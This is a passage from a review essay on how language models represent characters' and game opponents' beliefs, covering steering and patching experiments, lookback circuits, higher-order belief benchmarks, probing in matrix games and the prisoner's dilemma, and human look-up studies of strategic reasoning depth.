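| Mistral, both at once | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek, both at once | 63 | 74 | 38 |

The direction that best predicted the character's view had almost no effect on Mistral's answers. A different direction, taken from a probe for both views at once, doubled Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories. Part of this gain may come from a general push towards the outdated answer, which would raise accuracy on false-belief stories and lower it on true-belief ones. Both models show this pattern, and DeepSeek got hardly any more pairs right.

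The directions from the belief task also affected other tasks. Steering Mistral with them raised its accuracy from 30% to 40% on false-belief stories when the question was what the character would do next, and from 63.8% to 71.0% on ToMi, a separate set of stories. Similar steering left its score on a general knowledge test unchanged, so the directions aren't just making the model better at answering questions in general.

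However, steering can change more than what a character believes. In *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, Chulo and Joshi (2025) steered Gemma-3-4B and raised its accuracy on belief questions from 32.5% to 46.7%. Their probes detected more emotional processing and less questioning, and they attribute the improvement to emotional understanding.

### How a model looks up the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced step by step how a language model works out what a character believes in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*. They wrote their own set of stories, called CausalToM, because existing sets were hard to alter one detail at a time. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds, or answer "unknown" if the character has no way of knowing.

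They studied Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, which each answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. Most of the smaller models they tried did not. Each patching experiment used 80 pairs of stories whose questions the model had answered correctly.

The models use what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. The model makes two copies of a piece of information. One copy, the address, sits beside something that may be useful later. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. An attention head at the later token t gives an earlier token s a weight proportional to

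exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where the head computes q_t from the later hidden state and k_s from the earlier one, and d is their length. If q_t contains the pointer and k_s the matching address, the weight is large, and the head retrieves what is stored beside the address. This lets the model prepare for many possible questions without answering them all in advance.

When Llama-3-70B answers what Bob believes the bottle contains, it goes through four steps:

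1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for Bob and the bottle carry order markers, which record that Bob is the first character and the bottle the first object.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the token "beer" carries copies of both markers, along with its own marker as the first drink. This ties Bob, the bottle and the beer together.
3. The question mentions Bob and the bottle, and the model copies their markers to the last token of the prompt. Attention matches them to the copies at "beer" and retrieves the marker for "first drink".
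4. The last token holds this marker until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses it to retrieve the word "beer".

The best evidence for the order markers comes from a patch that makes the model give an answer that is correct for neither story. In the original story, Bob's beer comes first and the question is about Carla's coffee. In the other story, Carla comes first and has tea. Prakash and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from the tea story into the coffee story. Patching after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, because the state already held the word. Patching between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", because the patch transferred "first drink" and the first drink in the original story is beer.

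The circuit also correctly predicts when a patch should have no effect. When the researchers changed the order markers at the characters and objects but kept the drink tokens fixed, the model retrieved the wrong drink. When they let the drink tokens update too, the answer mostly stayed the same, because the pointer and the address had changed together.

### When one character can see another

Some of the stories add a sentence saying that Bob can observe Carla's actions, so Bob should know what is in Carla's cup. Prakash and colleagues found that the model gives this sentence its own marker, which it uses at later tokens to retrieve information about the character Bob can see.

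To locate this step, they took a story in which the character can't see the other and patched in hidden states from a version in which the character can. Patching the visibility sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink. Patching the question and answer tokens worked only after layer 31. Between layers 24 and 31, neither patch worked alone, but patching both places did. A lookback would produce this pattern, because changing only the pointer or only the address leaves the two mismatched.

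The researchers suspect that the model retrieves the observed character's order marker, but stories with two characters can't show whether it does. In stories with three characters, none of the three models reliably handled visibility.

The visibility step matters most for the question of belief. Without it, "What does Bob believe the bottle contains?" has the same answer as "What did Bob put in the bottle?", and a model could answer just by remembering which words go together. In the main stories, characters either know what a container holds or don't, so none of them has a false belief. Prakash and colleagues also told the model in the prompt that characters form beliefs only by acting or observing. They repeated some experiments on stories like Noor's and found similar lookbacks in Llama-3-70B, but they call this evidence preliminary.

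In this circuit, the model stores events with markers and works out a character's belief when a question requires it. Ehrlich and colleagues found a different mechanism in transformers trained to predict two interacting agents, where the hidden states held an up-to-date belief about each agent.

### Separating belief from reality

*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) studthe 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, Mistral and OLMo-2 using stories that state both a belief and a conflicting fact, such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red."

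Distributed alignment search identified the part of the hidden state that holds the colour. Replacing that part changed the model's answer about reality 89 to 95% as effectively as its answer about Anna's belief. The model therefore seems to store the colour in a form that doesn't indicate whose view it is. A separate part of the hidden state, at the question, selects between belief and reality. Swapping this part made the model answer from the other point of view without bringing in a colour from the other story.

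Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that distributed alignment search can exaggerate effects. Steele and colleagues compared their results with those from random subspaces, and removed the selecting parts during ordinary runs to confirm that the model uses them. But they tested few sentence templates.

They also compared beliefs that the text states with beliefs that the model must infer from what a character saw. In the base models, a subspace trained to control one type of belief kept 74 to 97% of its effect when applied to the other type. Changing whom the character saw changed inferred beliefs in 99% of cases but barely affected stated ones. The models thus appear to reach the same representation for stated and inferred beliefs in different ways.

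### Do the results survive a change of wording?

The main objection to claims that language models understand beliefs is that small changes to a story can break their performance. Steele and colleagues cite tests by Ullman in 2023 and by Shapira and colleagues in 2024, who concluded from such failures that models exploit shortcuts.

Models can miss a character's false belief or assume one where there is none. In *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026), all the Pythia and OLMo 2 models did best when the character knew as much as the reader, as Mistral did with Zhu and colleagues' stories. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite error using GridToM, a set of stories with video and text in which two coloured agents move between three rooms. The yellow agent sees the white one enter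 the red room and then goes into the green room. White then moves to the purple room, which yellow sees only if it has left its door open. Asked where yellow thinks white is, GPT-4o was right in 100% of the closed-door stories but only 6.2% of the open-door ones, where it almost always gave the outdated answer.

Probe results also depend on the wording of the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2024 experiments by Bortoletto and colleagues, in which larger and instruction-tuned models represented beliefs more reliably. The models' representations of the reader's view were fairly stable, but their representations of a character's view changed with variations in the prompt that shouldn't matter.

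Steele and colleagues designed their stories to block two common shortcuts. They randomised the order of the clauses so a model couldn't succeed by repeating the last colour, and included two colours so it couldn't just copy the only one. Three models with about 3 billion parameters failed or relied on the clause order, while three with about 7 billion succeeded regardless of order. These shortcuts therefore don't explain the larger models' success on these simple sentences.

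The evidence on whether the same internal parts handle different stories is mixed. Zhu and colleagues found that mostly the same attention heads were informative on two sets of stories (correlation 0.86), but the directions within those heads were only moderately similar. Prakash and colleagues found the same steps in similar layers for both of their story sets, but the information occupied different subspaces. A probe fitted to one kind of story may therefore fail on another even if the model does much the same calculation for both.

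*Mechanist* (2026) adds evidence that these parts matter. It reports "belief heads" in Pythia and OLMo models, and finds that the effects of masking them in Pythia-1B grew during training along with the model's ability to separate beliefs from facts.

### Looking up a belief or inferring one

A more serious objection for anyone interested in opponent models is that the stories state outright what a player in a game would have to work out, such as "Carla cannot observe Bob's actions." A model that can look up this sentence may still be unable to infer from a series of bets that an opponent bluffs.

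The inferred beliefs in Steele and colleagues' experiments partly answer this objection, because the model has to combine what happened with who saw it, but the text still states both. One of Zhu and colleagues' tasks is closer to play, because the model reads what a character did and has to infer what the character believed. Without steering, Mistral was right in 22% of the false-belief stories. Steering with directions from the simpler belief task raised this to 38%, still worse than guessing, and lowered its accuracy on true-belief stories from 91% to 73%.

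### Beliefs about beliefs

Researchers have trained probes on second-order beliefs as well as first-order ones, but the results are weak. Li and colleagues asked where the white agent thinks the yellow agent believes white is. In the false-belief cases, white sees yellow's door closed, but yellow opens it at that moment and sees white leave, or the reverse. White is then wrong about what yellow believes, so the first-order and second-order answers differ.

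One study trained probes on the attention heads of two 7-billion-parameter models, LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, to separate correct from incorrect statements about characters' beliefs. Steering the most informative heads raised accuracy on the second-order false-belief stories from 39.8% to 42.2% in the first model and from 37.8% to 46.6% in the second, so both still did worse than a coin flip. These experiments don't show that either model represents second-order beliefs well enough to use them.

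Many tests of second-order belief don't require it in the first place. If Anna and Ben both watch someone put a cake in the fridge, then what Anna thinks Ben thinks is just where the cake is. You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, measure how many separate events a question really depends on:

r = |{s_1, …, s_k}|

For a question that names k characters, s_j is the latest event that determines what the first j of them believe about each other. In the cake example, one event determines both levels of belief, so r = 1. If Anna moves the cake from the cupboard to the fridge while Ben secretly watches, the move determines what Anna believes, but an earlier event determines what she thinks Ben believes, so r = 2. By this measure, only 36.2% of the second-order questions in ToMi depend on two events.

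You et al. wrote new stories in which every level depends on a different event. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when models had to answer directly.

| Model | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.0 | 62.0 | 58.5 | 32.5 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.5 | 33.0 | 42.5 | 16.0 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.5 | 34.5 | 41.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 60.0 | 49.0 | 32.5 | 14.5 | 14.0 |

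Models do a lot better when they reason before answering, with the four models averaging 60.5% on fourth-order questions and 57.9% on fifth-order ones. People also found the questions hard, answering 33.3% correctly overall in a small test where they couldn't reread the stories.

You and colleagues examined how two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, produce direct answers. When the answer was right, blocking attention to the paragraph with the deciding event cut the answer's log-probability by 12 to 17, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. Blocking attention to the paragraphs for the intermediate levels had much less effect. Many wrong answers came from stopping too early. At the fourth order, 75% of Gemma's errors and 50% of Qwen's were the correct answer to a question with fewer characters. For these errors, blocking attention to the paragraph that settled the shorter question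 usually had the largest effect.

Patching also showed that information about each character travels from that character's name to the final token without passing through the other characters. The models may therefore search for an event that fits a list of names, instead of constructing Anna's view and then finding Ben's view within it. In a preliminary result, Steele and colleagues likewise found that models store second-order beliefs in the same part of the hidden state as first-order ones and use a new part to select between views. A model that works this way would carry information about what Anna thinks Ben thinks without nested reasoning, much as a player of the 11–20 game can reach a high level just by counting down.

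## Do language models form beliefs about their opponents and act on them?

When language models play games, their hidden states contain more accurate information about their opponents than the models give when asked, but this information affects their moves only weakly. Beliefs that a model writes down before moving appear to affect its moves more. The evidence comes mainly from two studies. Sobotka and colleagues probed models that had to move without reasoning first. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*, followed one reasoning model's beliefs from sentence to sentence. Unlike the stories about Noor's milk and Bob's beer, which state who did and saw what, these games required the models to infer an opponent's strategy from its moves.

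### Three games with something to infer

Sobotka and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, on three games:

- In repeated matrix games, the model and its opponent each choose A or B. The model sees a table of random payoffs and all the moves so far, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent plays A.
- In an enlarged version of Kuhn poker, three copies of the model each receive one card from a deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card wins.
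- In The Chameleon, three of the four players know a secret word from a list of 16, and the fourth, the chameleon, has to hide that it doesn't. Each player says one related word, and they then vote on who the chameleon is. Copies of the model play all four roles.

The researchers trained linear probes on the hidden state at the last token before the model's move, and also asked the model directly for the same information. The probes were more accurate for four of the five facts tested: the opponent's strategy, the equilibrium of an unfamiliar payoff table, an opponent's card and the chameleon's identity. Asking was more accurate only for the secret word, for which the researchers didn't train a probe but compared the hidden state with the model's own vectors for the 16 words.

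The comparison somewhat favours the probes. For the matrix games, the probes trained on 2,600 games labelled with the right answers, while the model answered without examples. This training may explain some of the gap, although the probes also beat a baseline that always gives the most common or average answer. The models also had to answer in a single line. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason first, answered more accurately in nearly all the tests.

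### What the network works out for itself

Sobotka and colleagues fitted a linear predictor to the raw contents of Llama's prompt. It nearly matched the probe in predicting the opponent's strategy, but not the opponent's type, and it did no better than chance on the equilibrium.

The reason is that neither the type nor the equilibrium can be written as a weighted sum of the inputs. Suppose the model earns a and b for playing A against A and B, and c and d for playing B. In a zero-sum game with no stable pair of fixed actions, the opponent's equilibrium probability of playing A is

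q = (d − b) / (a − b − c + d)

which is a ratio. In the type task, the prompt gives two candidate strategies, such as playing A 28% or 63% of the time, and the model has to work out which one the opponent follows. Whether a long run of As points to the first candidate or the second depends on which of them plays A more often, and a weighted sum can't capture that.

The researchers also measured how much each layer's hidden states reduce the number of bits needed to encode the opponent's type. The reduction was almost zero in early layers and peaked in later layers, at about 46% in Llama, 45% in Qwen and 17% in gpt-oss. Together with the raw-input comparison, this is good evidence that the networks compute the opponent's type and don't just store the moves.

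### Longer chains of inference

The models did much worse when they had to combine several inferences. Sobotka and colleagues compared three versions of the type task:

- With one hop, the prompt gives each type's strategy, and the model matches the opponent's moves to the closer one.
- With two hops, each type has one strategy for blue rounds and another for red rounds, so the model has to keep separate counts.
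- With three hops, the prompt gives only a payoff table for each type. The model has to derive each type's equilibrium strategy before it can compare them with the moves.

Probes on the larger models identified the type more than 75% of the time with one hop and less than 65% with two. With three hops, accuracy fell further or stayed about level, in some cases near chance. Accuracy declined in the same way when the probe was a small neural network, so the decline probably didn't happen because the information became too complex for a linear probe to detect.

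Some of the decline may come from weaker evidence. In the sample prompt for three hops, the formula above gives one type a 51% probability of playing A and the other 70%. After 15 moves, an ideal observer would pick the right type about 78% of the time, compared with about 92% in the one-hop sample, where the probabilities are 28% and 63%. But weaker evidence can't explain the drop from one hop to two, because the types in the two-hop sample are very easy to tell apart: one plays A in 82% of red rounds and the other in 5%. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better with two hops than with one.

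When every version of the prompt also included the payoffs, the models' share of best responses fell from one hop to two, then rose to 94% for Llama and 86% for Qwen with three hops, even though the type was hardest to read there. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that the models responded directly to the moves and payoffs without representing a type.

There may be a simpler explanation. The opponents in the three-hop version play equilibrium strategies, and an opponent's mixed equilibrium strategy makes the model's two actions equally good. For example, A and B both earn about 6.4 against the first type in the sample prompt. If the researchers counted ties as correct, the model could not make a mistake in such a game.

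### First and last moves

The opponent's first and latest moves were easier to read from Llama's hidden state than the moves in between. In round 15, probes for those two moves became nearly perfect after about 20 passes through their training data, while probes for the middle moves took longer. Sobotka and colleagues compare this with people's tendency to remember the beginning and end of a list, and warn that an opponent could exploit it by behaving well early and late and cheating in between.

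They didn't test that strategy, and the probes don't show that Llama gives the first and last moves more weight. The latest move is near the end of the prompt, so a clear trace of it in the hidden state is unsurprising. A more direct test would change one past move at a time and measure how much the model's belief about the opponent shifts. If the opponent's strategy is fixed, every move should count equally.

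### How beliefs change with each move

Sobotka and colleagues used the Bayesian coherence coefficient to test whether the models update their beliefs correctly. This measure, introduced in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025), compares the change in a model's belief with the change that Bayes' rule requires.

In the one-hop sample, type 1 plays A with probability 0.28 and B with 0.72, and type 2 plays A with probability 0.63 and B with 0.37. Let b be the probability that the model gives to type 1. After each move, the log odds, log(b/(1 − b)), should change by the log of type 1's probability of making that move divided by type 2's.

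If the opponent plays B, the log odds of type 1 should rise by ln(0.72/0.37) = 0.67, so a model that began at 50% should now give type 1 a probability of 66%. If the opponent then plays A, the log odds should change by ln(0.28/0.63) = −0.81, and the probability should fall to 46%. A model that moved only from 50% to 58% after the first move would have changed its log odds by 0.32, about half the correct amount.

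The coefficient is the correlation between the observed and the correct changes over many games:

BCC = corr(Δ_observed, Δ_correct)

A model whose changes were all exactly half the correct size would still score 1, so the researchers also report the slope of the line relating observed to correct changes, which should be 1.

Imran and colleagues measured these changes using the probabilities models give to words. In one example, they tested how far a stated preference for "social observers" shifts a model's guess about someone's favourite author from Shakespeare to Jane Austen. The coefficient rose with model size, from 0.48 for a small GPT-2 model to 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with 15 billion parameters. Every model changed its beliefs too little, with slopes between about 0.3 and 0.5 in the models they list.

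Sobotka and colleagues applied the measure to beliefs read by probes and tracked it through each game. The probed beliefs started with higher coefficients than the stated ones, and Llama's early changes in the matrix games were about the right size. But the coefficient fell below half its starting value by round 10 in the matrix games and by the third turn in the other two, and the changes became too small. The coefficients for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, based on their stated beliefs, fell more slowly.

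This decline could occur even if the models reason equally well throughout a game. A network might track the share of As among the opponent's moves instead of their number. The fifteenth move can change that share by at most a fifteenth, whereas the correct change in log odds is just as large in round 15 as in round 1. As the signal shrinks, noise in the probe's readings would also lower the correlation. A player needs only the share of As to best-respond to a fixed opponent, so the network may not need the growing certainty that Bayes' rule requires.

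### From belief to move

To test whether these beliefs influence play, Sobotka and colleagues steered the models by adding the probe's weights to the hidden state. They then checked whether the model's action probabilities moved closer to those it showed in games where the new belief was true. This happened in about 70% of trials in the matrix games, where chance is 50%. In poker, the rate for gpt-oss was only about 50%, and the results for The Chameleon were also at chance. The Chameleon result is weak evidence, because the steering vector came from the same makeshift method that had done poorly at detecting the secret word.

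The comparison target is also hard to match, because a poker opponent who really holds a strong card bets differently, which gives the comparison game a different betting history. A steered model still sees the original bets, and changing its belief about the card cannot make up for that difference.

Without steering the models, the researchers also estimated how many points the decoded beliefs could earn. In 1,000 matrix games, a player who best-responded to the belief decoded from a model's hidden state would have earned more than the model in about 95% of games. This comparison treats the model's own play as a mix of A and B, so the model loses even if it gives the worse action only a small probability. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama closed only 34% of the gap between random play and the best possible play, and best-responding to its decoded belief would have closed 96%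 of the rest.

However, most of this improvement doesn't depend on knowing the opponent. With random payoffs, one action is better against both of the opponent's moves in half of all games. We calculate that a player who assumes every opponent plays A half the time would cover about 87% of the distance between random and best play, if the true probabilities of playing A are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the probing experiments. A player with no information about the opponent could therefore get roughly four fifths of the gain from the decoded belief. The models' main problem in these games seems to be comparing payoffs, and only a small part of the shortfall can come from neglecting what they know about the opponent.

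A bias towards the letter A explains some of the failure. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but when B was the best response, the probability it gave B was much lower and varied widely. The bias towards A remained when the researchers listed B first.

Adding the decoded belief to the prompt weakened this bias and changed the models' moves considerably, but didn't reliably raise their scores. Riemer and colleagues found something similar when they told Llama-3 70B its partner's next move in rock-paper-scissors. The model still scored 0.24 per round below the best response, while a simple learning program that had to learn how its partner played scored 0.08 below.

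### A reasoning model in the prisoner's dilemma

Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it moves. The model played 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, each lasting 30 rounds. Players earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. The prompt showed the previous ten rounds and gave a 70% chance that the game would continue.

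The model faced five fixed strategies. One always cooperated, one always defected, and one chose at random. Tit-for-tat copied the model's last move, and the "grim" strategy cooperated until the model defected, then defected for the rest of the game.

After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers cut the text off and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies the opponent was following, and whether to cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability the model gave each answer. This shows what the model would answer if interrupted, and the list of options may introduce hypotheses it hadn't considered. The table compares the answers, in percent, before and after the full reasoning. Random guessing would identify the opponent's strategy 20% of the time.

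| Opponent | Identified, before | Identified, after | Probability of best action, before | Probability of best action, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 1.7 | 87.8 | 27.1 | 83.3 |
| Always defects | 90.6 | 96.0 | 34.2 | 93.6 |
| Random | 0.0 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 86.8 |
| Grim | 9.7 | 20.7 | 40.7 | 87.9 |
| Tit-for-tat | 49.3 | 51.4 | 71.3 | 35.2 |

Reasoning clearly helped the model recognise an opponent who always cooperates. The low scores for the grim strategy are partly unavoidable, because that strategy is indistinguishable from constant cooperation until the model defects, and from constant defection ten rounds later.

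The model's success at identifying an opponent often didn't match its success at playing against it. The model rarely recognised the random player, yet usually chose the best action against it, because defecting is best against any opponent whose moves don't depend on the model's. Much of the improvement in the last column is a general shift towards defection. Before reasoning, the model gave defection a probability of about 30% against the random player, tit-for-tat and both unconditional players. After reasoning, the probability was 83 to 94% against the random and unconditional players, and 65% against tit-for-tat.

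This shift lowers the model's expected score against tit-for-tat. Always cooperating earns 3/(1 − 0.7) = 10 points on average, and always defecting earns 5 + 0.7 × 1/(1 − 0.7) = 7.3. The model tended to cooperate when it had identified tit-for-tat and to defect when it hadn't, which is the clearest sign in these games that its belief affects its choices. As rounds of mutual defection accumulated, it increasingly mistook tit-for-tat for a player that always defects.

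The two are indistinguishable after ten such rounds, so this isn't necessarily an error of inference. The model could have tested its belief by cooperating once, and would have lost only one point against a constant defector.

### Which comes first, the belief or the decision?

The model usually settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on a move. Its answer about the opponent reached its final value at a median of 29% of the way through the reasoning for constant defectors, 40% for constant cooperators, and 88% for tit-for-tat, while the decision settled at 98%. For every opponent, changes in the belief predicted later changes in the decision better than the reverse. The difference was largest for the two opponents the model identified most reliably.

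This order could simply reflect the prompt, which instructed the model to think about its opponent's likely action and about which action served its own long-run interest, in that order. If the model follows the prompt, it will write about the opponent first and its own move later, so the answers to the two questions will change in that order even if the belief doesn't cause the decision.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues also deleted sentences one at a time and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. In a game against the constant cooperator, deleting the sentence that noted the opponent's consistent cooperation affected the later sentences where the belief stabilized. The written reasoning therefore influences what follows. But the researchers never altered a hidden state, so the experiment doesn't identify an internal belief that causes the model's move.

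The model also abandoned correct answers as it reasoned. In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds where it ended up with the wrong opponent, it had identified the right one earlier. In one round, it was almost certain for about 17 sentences that the opponent was tit-for-tat, then reread one of its own earlier defections and dropped the idea.

The 94.6% figure is less damning than it sounds, because the model already favoured tit-for-tat in about half of these games before it started reasoning, and its answers fluctuated over dozens of sentences, so the right answer could easily come up at some point. Still, the model grew more confident in later rounds whether or not it was right, and wrote fewer sentences that expressed confusion.

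### Words the model never wrote

To look for ideas missing from the written reasoning, Tirapongprasert and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026. For each layer ℓ it estimates a matrix

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

J_ℓ is the average effect of a small change in layer ℓ at token t on the final layer at the same token or a later one. Multiplying a hidden state by J_ℓ and applying the model's output layer gives a ranking of the words that the state makes more likely, either immediately or later.

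In one round against tit-for-tat, "exploit" appeared near the top of this ranking 605 tokens before the model wrote it. The researchers recorded the top 20 words at each token across all games. In 96.9% of rounds, words such as "vulnerable", "sucker" and "naive" appeared in the ranking but not in the written reasoning. The same was true of words about exploitation in 73.9% of rounds, words about punishment in 70.6%, and words about reciprocity in only 2.4%.

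Some of these words fit the opponent's strategy. Words about exploitation were rarest against the constant defector, which cannot be exploited. Words about punishment were more common against tit-for-tat and the grim strategy than against either unconditional player, but they were most common against the random player, which does not punish.

A word has many chances to reach the top 20 in a long text, and a discussion of defection could raise the rank of "sucker" by association alone. The researchers don't report how often unrelated words appear there, and they suggest removing concepts like "sucker" from the hidden states as future work. For now, the rankings can be used to form hypotheses about what the model considers, but they don't show that unwritten fears of exploitation change its moves.

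### Written and unwritten beliefs

Sobotka and colleagues found a weak link between belief and action, and Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that the two move together, but they studied different links. The models in the matrix games had to infer the opponent's strategy and choose a move within a single pass through the network, whereas the reasoning model could write "the opponent always cooperates" and then read that sentence while deciding.

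The results are consistent with each other if written beliefs influence a model's moves more than unwritten ones. When Sobotka and colleagues put a decoded belief into the prompt, the models' moves changed a lot. Reasoning models also showed much less bias towards one letter, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated its beliefs about the opponent in its reasoning. The studies are hard to compare directly, though, because they used different models and games, and neither ran the same model with and without written reasoning.

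Writing out a belief doesn't guarantee a good move either. Riemer and colleagues tested the 32-billion-parameter version of the same DeepSeek model against tit-for-tat. The model predicted 88.9% of its partner's moves but fell 4.8 points a round short of the best response, compared with 0.25 for their simple learning program. Tit-for-tat's next move is easy to predict because it copies the model's last one, but playing well against it requires knowing how it will react to the move the model is about to make.

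### Unused knowledge or the wrong direction?

The weak steering results could mean that the models encode information about their opponents but don't use it, or that the probe's weights were the wrong vector to steer with.

A direction that accurately reads the opponent's type from a hidden state can still be poor for steering. Suppose the hidden state holds two numbers. The first is +1 or −1 depending on the opponent's type, plus noise, and the second is the same noise alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and recovers the type perfectly. Steering with this probe raises the first number and lowers the second by the same amount. But the opponent's type affects only the first number, so half of this change is one that no opponent would cause.

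The average difference between the two types' hidden states avoids this problem. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared it with probes in three language models, adjusting the steering strength so that each method disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe changed the models' answers only 21 to 64% as much as steering with the average difference. For sentiment, the best probe worked about as well.

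Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, likewise report that probes often find directions that barely affect the rest of the network. Restricting probes to directions that do affect the output improved steering scores by 17 to 118% and lowered probe accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ehrlich and colleagues' results with small transformers are consistent with this, since reversing a probe steered the models badly, while a map fitted from beliefs to hidden states steered them well.

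Even a better vector might fail if the network uses the same direction for several purposes. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports such a case in a medical language model. About 88% of the steering signal overlapped with what the task required, and the probe's confidence was unrelated to the effect of steering.

Sobotka and colleagues reply that the two explanations are largely the same. Every component that reads a hidden state first applies a linear map to it, so the rest of the network can easily access whatever a linear probe can read. If the network acts on some other, less accurate representation, it is still failing to use good information. This is a fair defence of the claim that useful information goes unused. It doesn't show that steering measures how much the model relies on its belief, because a badly chosen vector can have a weak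 effect even when the model relies on that belief heavily.

Two details of the matrix-game experiment make the steering result even harder to interpret. The researchers steered the opponent's strategy, the only variable that could be predicted nearly as well from raw inputs as from the hidden state. The probe may therefore have been adding up stored moves rather than reading a belief that the network had computed. The researchers also added the vector to Llama at layer 10 of 80, so the 70 later layers could process the moves in the prompt again and undo the change. Steering still worked in 70% of trials, which suggests that the models do use some of the information they encode about their opponents.

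### Stronger models and opponents with beliefs of their own

Both studies examined the internals of open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and their clearest results come from games against opponents with fixed strategies. Stronger models may have less trouble acting on their beliefs. Sobotka and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 mini, without a written reasoning step. They couldn't access its hidden states, so they compared its play with the best response to its own stated beliefs. When games had two actions, the best response would have earned more in only 8.5% of them. This rose to 28.1% with three actions, so the model had more trouble acting on its beliefs in a slightly larger game.

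The gap is wider in richer settings. On the hard household tasks of Juneja and colleagues, Gemini-Pro correctly answered 63% of the questions about who knew what but completed only 7% of the tasks, although the tasks were chosen partly because models had failed at them.

Neither study tests for second-order beliefs, and the fixed opponents have no beliefs about the model for it to represent. In The Chameleon, however, a chameleon plays better if it can tell whom the others suspect. The probes covered only the secret word and the chameleon's identity, but each player's vote records whom that player suspects, so the same games already contain the labels needed to train a probe for second-order beliefs.

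## Can the depth of reasoning be measured inside a brain or a network?

Researchers have found signs of strategic depth in the payoffs that people look up and in their brain activity, but they interpret these signs using reasoning levels estimated from people's choices. In a network, a researcher could also change one step of the reasoning and check whether the later steps change.

### The payoffs people look up

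A person can't respond to a payoff they have never seen. To learn which payoffs people could have considered, experimenters can hide a game's payoffs in boxes on a computer screen and record which boxes people open. Crawford (2006), in *Look-Ups as the Windows of the Strategic Soul*, traces the method to a bargaining experiment that Camerer, Johnson and colleagues ran in the early 1990s. Two players had three rounds to agree on how to divide a sum of money, which shrank from about $5.00 to $2.50 and then to $1.25. To find the equilibrium offer, a player has to work backwards from the last round. But 10% of the players never looked up the third-round sum and 19% never looked up the second-round sum, so they can't have worked backwards, whatever they offered. When the experimenters taught players to reason backwards, without telling them how to search, the players looked up the sums in close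 to the expected order.

*Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games* (Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta, 2000) applied the method to 18 matrix games with 8 to 16 hidden payoffs each. Players could reveal one payoff at a time, as often as they liked, but couldn't take notes. A level-1 player, who expects the opponent to choose at random, needs only their own payoffs. A level-2 player needs the opponent's payoffs to work out what a level-1 opponent would do, and then their own payoffs against that action.

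The researchers used two requirements to link look-ups to reasoning. Occurrence means that a player opens every box that a given way of reasoning needs. Adjacency means that the player also opens the boxes for each comparison one right after the other. The researchers checked both on people they had taught to find equilibria and paid for finding them. These people met Occurrence for equilibrium reasoning in 98% of cases. They met Adjacency in 94% of the cases where they found the equilibrium and 47% of those where they didn't.

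The look-ups changed the estimated mix of players. Based on choices alone, many people seemed to rule out the opponent's clearly bad actions and treat the rest as equally likely. This strategy usually leads to the same choice as level-2 reasoning but needs different look-ups, and people's look-ups fitted level 2 better. With look-ups included, nearly half of the players were classified as level 1 and nearly half as level 2.

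Two-person guessing games separate the levels more sharply. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, had 88 people play 16 of them. Each player has a range of allowed guesses and a target, and earns more the closer their guess is to their target times the partner's guess. In one game, the player guesses between 300 and 500 with a target of 0.7, and the partner guesses between 100 and 900 with a target of 1.5:

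- A level-1 player expects the middle of the partner's range, 500, and guesses 0.7 × 500 = 350.
- A level-2 player expects a level-1 partner, who takes the middle of the player's own range, 400, and guesses 1.5 × 400 = 600. The player therefore guesses 0.7 × 600 = 420.
- A level-3 player expects the partner to guess 1.5 × 350 = 525, and guesses 367.5.
- The equilibrium guess is 500.

Of the 88 people, 43 exactly matched one of these rules in at least seven games. Twenty of them matched level 1, 12 matched level 2, 3 matched level 3 and 8 matched equilibrium. Each game allowed 200 to 800 different guesses, so this many exact matches would be very unlikely by chance.

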